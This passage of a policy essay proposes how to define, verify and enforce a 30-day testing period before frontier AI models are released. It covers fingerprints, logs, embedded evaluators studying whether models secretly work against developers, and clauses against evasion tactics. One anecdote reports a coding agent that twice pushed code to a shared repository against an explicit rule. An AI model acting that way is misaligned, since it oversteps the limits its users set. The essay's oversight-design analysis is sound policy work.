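All three older laws give authorities time to object and let them end the wait early. The EPA, for instance, can allow production as soon as it finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. In an AI law, this power would defeat the purpose of a minimum testing period, because evaluators need the remaining days even when the first results are good.

The drug law's 30-day wait is also a poor precedent for a 30-day wait before an AI model's general release. It comes before a drug is first used in a trial, when few people will take it, and long before the company can sell it. A wait before a model's limited release or internal deployment is a closer equivalent.

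The comparison is weakest for internal use. Chemical law exempts small quantities made solely for research if the company warns the people involved of known risks. A similar exemption for AI would leave out the dangers that METR thinks can arise while a developer is still studying a model. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, because an AI company's staff can use an unreleased model for months without anyone outside knowing. Mergers and drug trials are harder to hide, since a merger changes who owns a company and a trial needs patients and doctors.

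### What each kind of evidence can prove

A regulator with a filing system needs the date in its own letter, the fingerprint of the weights customers are using, and the date customers received them to prove that a developer released a model too early. The regulator already has the letter, can inspect the fingerprint, and can usually find the release date in the developer's announcement. Evidence from inside the company matters for questions the regulator cannot settle from a filing, such as whether staff used the model during a ban on research.

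Similarly, under California's SB 53, companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, supports this approach but says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. A date is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, although the available records differ considerably in what they can prove.

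A fingerprint of a model's weights is strong evidence that those weights existed by the date it was filed, but it does not show when the developer finished them or whether training continued elsewhere.

Training logs fill part of that gap. They normally record when each step ran, how well the model was predicting and when the software saved a checkpoint. But the developer keeps the logs and could alter them. The law could require developers to send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's log that evening. If a developer edited the 3 May log in June, it would no longer match the fingerprint sent on 3 May. This would expose later editing, but not an entry that was false when written or a training run that the developer left out.

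An inspector could test a suspicious log by repeating a small part of the training. The inspector would start from one checkpoint, run the next few hundred steps on the same data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved checkpoint, since small differences between chips make an exact match unlikely. The method requires expensive hardware and access to the company's training data, so regulators would probably reserve it for serious disputes.

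Computing records are harder for a developer to falsify if another company owns the data centre. Invoices, electricity use and records of which chips were busy can reveal a large training run missing from the training logs. They are much less useful for finding small changes. A developer running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 300,000 chip-days. Fine-tuning a model on 100 chips for two days takes 200 chip-days, less than 0.1% of that total, which could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. It is also hard to tell reinforcement learning from customer use in computing records, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

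Access logs are the best evidence of whether evaluators could work. They record connections, completed requests and errors, and evaluators can keep their own copy so that a dispute doesn't depend on one side's records. If the agreed limit was 1,000 runs a day and both copies show 80 successful runs on 12 May, the regulator can exclude that day from the count. The logs don't prove that the evaluators were using the model in the filing, so an inspector would also have to check the model's fingerprint.

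Customer access logs can similarly establish the end event, especially for limited releases with no public launch date. A partner's records could confirm or contradict the developer's.

Employees can reveal what none of these records contain, such as why someone acted. In a merger case from July 2026, the FTC's complaint, as described by Davis Polk, alleged that Edwards Lifesciences paid $115 million for a medical device company when deals above $119.5 million required a filing. It also invested $25 million in the seller. Edwards later said that no filing was necessary because the price was "below the threshold!" and that this was "Intentional". Without those statements, the price might have looked like a coincidence. The companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC called its largest penalty for a failure to file.

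Regulators cannot rely on whistleblowers for routine enforcement, because nobody can predict whether or when one will come forward. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside group. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others. A law could protect employees who tell the regulator that their company gave a false start date, and let them do so without first asking the company which information is confidential.

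### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could check its records as events happen. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent outside team access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk assessment teams. They would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company followed its stated practices.

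Such a team could do a lot to establish dates by checking when engineers scheduled a run, asking why a job continued after the company had declared the model complete, and comparing the release candidate with other checkpoints. Its usefulness would depend on what it was allowed to access and who it could report its findings to.

METR's stay at Anthropic is the longest documented of this kind. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks, to study its pace of progress, and published its findings on 5 November. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check. A regulator should not have to do so, and could receive the full evidence in confidence even if the public version omitted it.

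METR had already shown that it would contradict Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were not detailed enough. For a review of the same report, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This access helped METR examine an argument, but establishing a date would require the underlying logs, since a company's answer about when training ended is only another statement by the company.

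Sam Altman responded to Amodei's September proposal by promising the same kind of access at OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four groups, but their initial work is narrower.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI | Relevant access or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints |
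| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Relevant checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Quality of tests carried out after training | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' inner workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

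METR's access is the most useful for dating a model, because checkpoints and training records could show when that reinforcement learning run ended. But METR's task is to look for misbehaviour, and its access covers only one run, so another could continue elsewhere without METR seeing it. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the arrangement with METR extremely narrow, though he considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

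Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The assessors do not have access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which is the task closest to enforcing a testing period. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI says that access should depend on what each assessment needs and that it has to balance openness against security and confidentiality.

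Publication rules would also matter in a dispute about dates. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that training had resumed after the declared end date. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could not find the logs, Apollo could publish the refusal but not the engineer's account. A law would need to let embedded evaluators report such an account directly to the regulator, who could then demand the logs.

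### Whether anyone can check Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic's promise not to use new frontier models for capabilities research for 14 days is a difficult case, because the company makes no filing and any such research would take place in private. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs use the new model, or publishing such a log. Its author compares the promise to the written rules he gives his coding agents, one of which twice pushed code to a shared repository despite a rule against it in capital letters. He regards written rules as requests unless software enforces them.

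Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In the same essay, he argues for legislation because he thinks the public should not rely on big technology firms' self-regulation alone. He also suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project is safety work or capabilities research. Tech Trenches replies that his warning about self-regulation describes Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

The critic is right that outsiders cannot currently verify the wait, though this is not evidence that Anthropic will break its promise. Amodei explains how a future law might make verification possible, but not why anyone should rely on the promise before then. METR's stay does not provide a reason either, because it ended a month before Anthropic announced the rule.

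Anthropic could make the promise easier to check without waiting for Congress. On the day it finished a model, it could send the fingerprint to an outside group, which would record the date. Without such a record, staff could count the wait from 24 April even if the weights became final on 1 May. They could then begin research on 8 May instead of 15 May, after only half the promised wait.

The company would also need to log every job that used those weights, with its purpose and the person who started it. An evaluator could then inspect a random sample. If staff ran 2,000 jobs during the 14 days and 40 of them broke the rule, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one violation. A sample of 150 would raise the chance to about 96%. These figures assume that the log is complete and that the evaluator recognises any violation in the sample. Some jobs would be hard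 to classify as either safety work or capabilities research.

### Ways around the rule

A filing date is of little use if a developer can choose what to file or decide what counts as release. Merger law addresses such tactics in section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), under which the authorities disregard any transaction or other device used to avoid the law and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. In one example, a company sells 20 shops over five successive days through five contracts, each small enough to avoid a filing. The authorities would treat the contracts as one sale.

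The principle applies whether a device delays a filing or eliminates it, as the FTC explained in a case against Canon and Toshiba. The FTC alleged that they had used a specially created company to close a deal before filing and waiting. Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

An AI law could include the same general clause, but specific clauses would be easier for honest developers to follow and for regulators to enforce.

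| Way around the rule | Clause that closes it |
|---|---|
| File a weak placeholder so that the period expires before the real model is ready | The developer may release only weights whose fingerprint is in the filing, and an unused filing lapses after 60 days |
| Give a new model the name of an old version | The fingerprint identifies the model, and a material change requires a new period regardless of the name |
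| Call a public launch a preview | Release means any outside use except evaluation, whatever the developer calls it |
| Divide a large improvement into small updates | The regulator compares each update with the last fully tested version |
| Release the model through a sister company | Companies under common control count as one developer |
| Give evaluators a login but almost no capacity | The period starts only at the agreed usage limit |
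| Hold back a worrying test result until the last week | The filing is incomplete until it contains every relevant result the developer already has |

The clause on test results resembles an EPA rule. A chemical company that adds information during the review may have to start again unless it can show that it did not know the information, and could not reasonably have found it, when it filed. The exception is important for AI because evaluators are supposed to discover new things during the testing period, and restarting the count when they do would punish the developer for letting them look. That objection does not apply if the count restarts because the developer had hidden a result from March.

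The general clause would still be useful against tactics nobody had predicted, but it requires proof of purpose. Edwards's own messages provided unusually clear evidence of that. A developer that releases five updates in five weeks may be evading a limit or fixing bugs, and a regulator who treats every such pattern as evasion would make it risky for developers to fix bugs. Regulators should therefore rely mainly on the specific clauses.

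Penalties modelled on merger law would be too small to deter a large AI company. In the running example, a developer that launched on 20 May instead of 5 June would be 16 days early and, at $53,088 a day, would face a maximum fine of about $850,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's extra duties begin, takes in more than that in a day.

A law could instead set the daily fine as a share of revenue, or take all the revenue the model earned before its lawful release date. It could also require the developer to withdraw the model until the testing period ended. Nobody can recall downloadable weights, so the financial penalty for releasing them early would have to be heavier. Legislators could make the officer who signs a knowingly false declaration personally liable, so that a company could not treat the whole penalty as a business expense.

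### A model definition

The following definition combines a filing with working access:

1. A developer may release a frontier model no earlier than 30 days after its start date.
2. The start date is the day the regulator receives a complete filing for the release candidate or the day outside evaluators have working access to it, whichever is later. The regulator confirms this date in writing.
3. A complete filing contains the fingerprint of the weights, a signed statement that the developer intends to release them, a description of their safeguards, all relevant test results the developer has, and the usage limits agreed with evaluators.
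4. The count stops while working access fails. A material change requires a new 30-day period, and any smaller change requires ten days. A false statement or a withheld result makes the filing incomplete from the beginning.
5. Release means letting anyone outside the developer use the model, or download its weights, for any purpose except evaluating it. Companies under common control count as one developer.
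6. The regulator disregards any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid these rules.

Legislators could add an exception to the first clause if they wanted a shorter wait for selected partners. Without that exception, the definition gives these dates for the developer that finalized its weights on 1 May and planned to launch on 20 May.

| What happens | Start date | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
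| Developer files on 1 May, and evaluators get access on 6 May | 6 May | 5 June |
| Developer files and gives access on 1 May | 1 May | 31 May |
| Filing of 1 May lacks test results, which the developer adds on 8 May | 8 May | 7 June |
| Developer files only the 10 April checkpoint | None for the final weights | None for the final weights |
| On 25 May an employee reveals a withheld result, and the developer adds it on 27 May | 27 May | 26 June |

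Suppose the developer launches on 20 May anyway and calls it a "public preview". The regulator's letter gives 6 May as the start date, an inspector matches the fingerprint on the company's servers to the filing, and the company's announcement gives the launch date. The regulator can prove the breach from these records without establishing when training ended.

If the developer had used different weights, the inspector would find no match, and the launch would be unlawful because nobody had filed those weights. If the developer had disguised an old copy on the inspected server while customers used a new one elsewhere, the fingerprint check would not detect the deception. Unannounced inspections would help, as would sending the same questions to the filed model and, through a customer account, to the model customers use. A large difference in the answers would justify searching the developer's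 other servers.

The definition lets staff use the 10 April checkpoint from the day it is ready. A legislator could add a waiting period before internal use, also starting with a filing, but the regulator would then have to detect use that no customer sees. That would require job logs and an evaluator inside the company with the right to read them.
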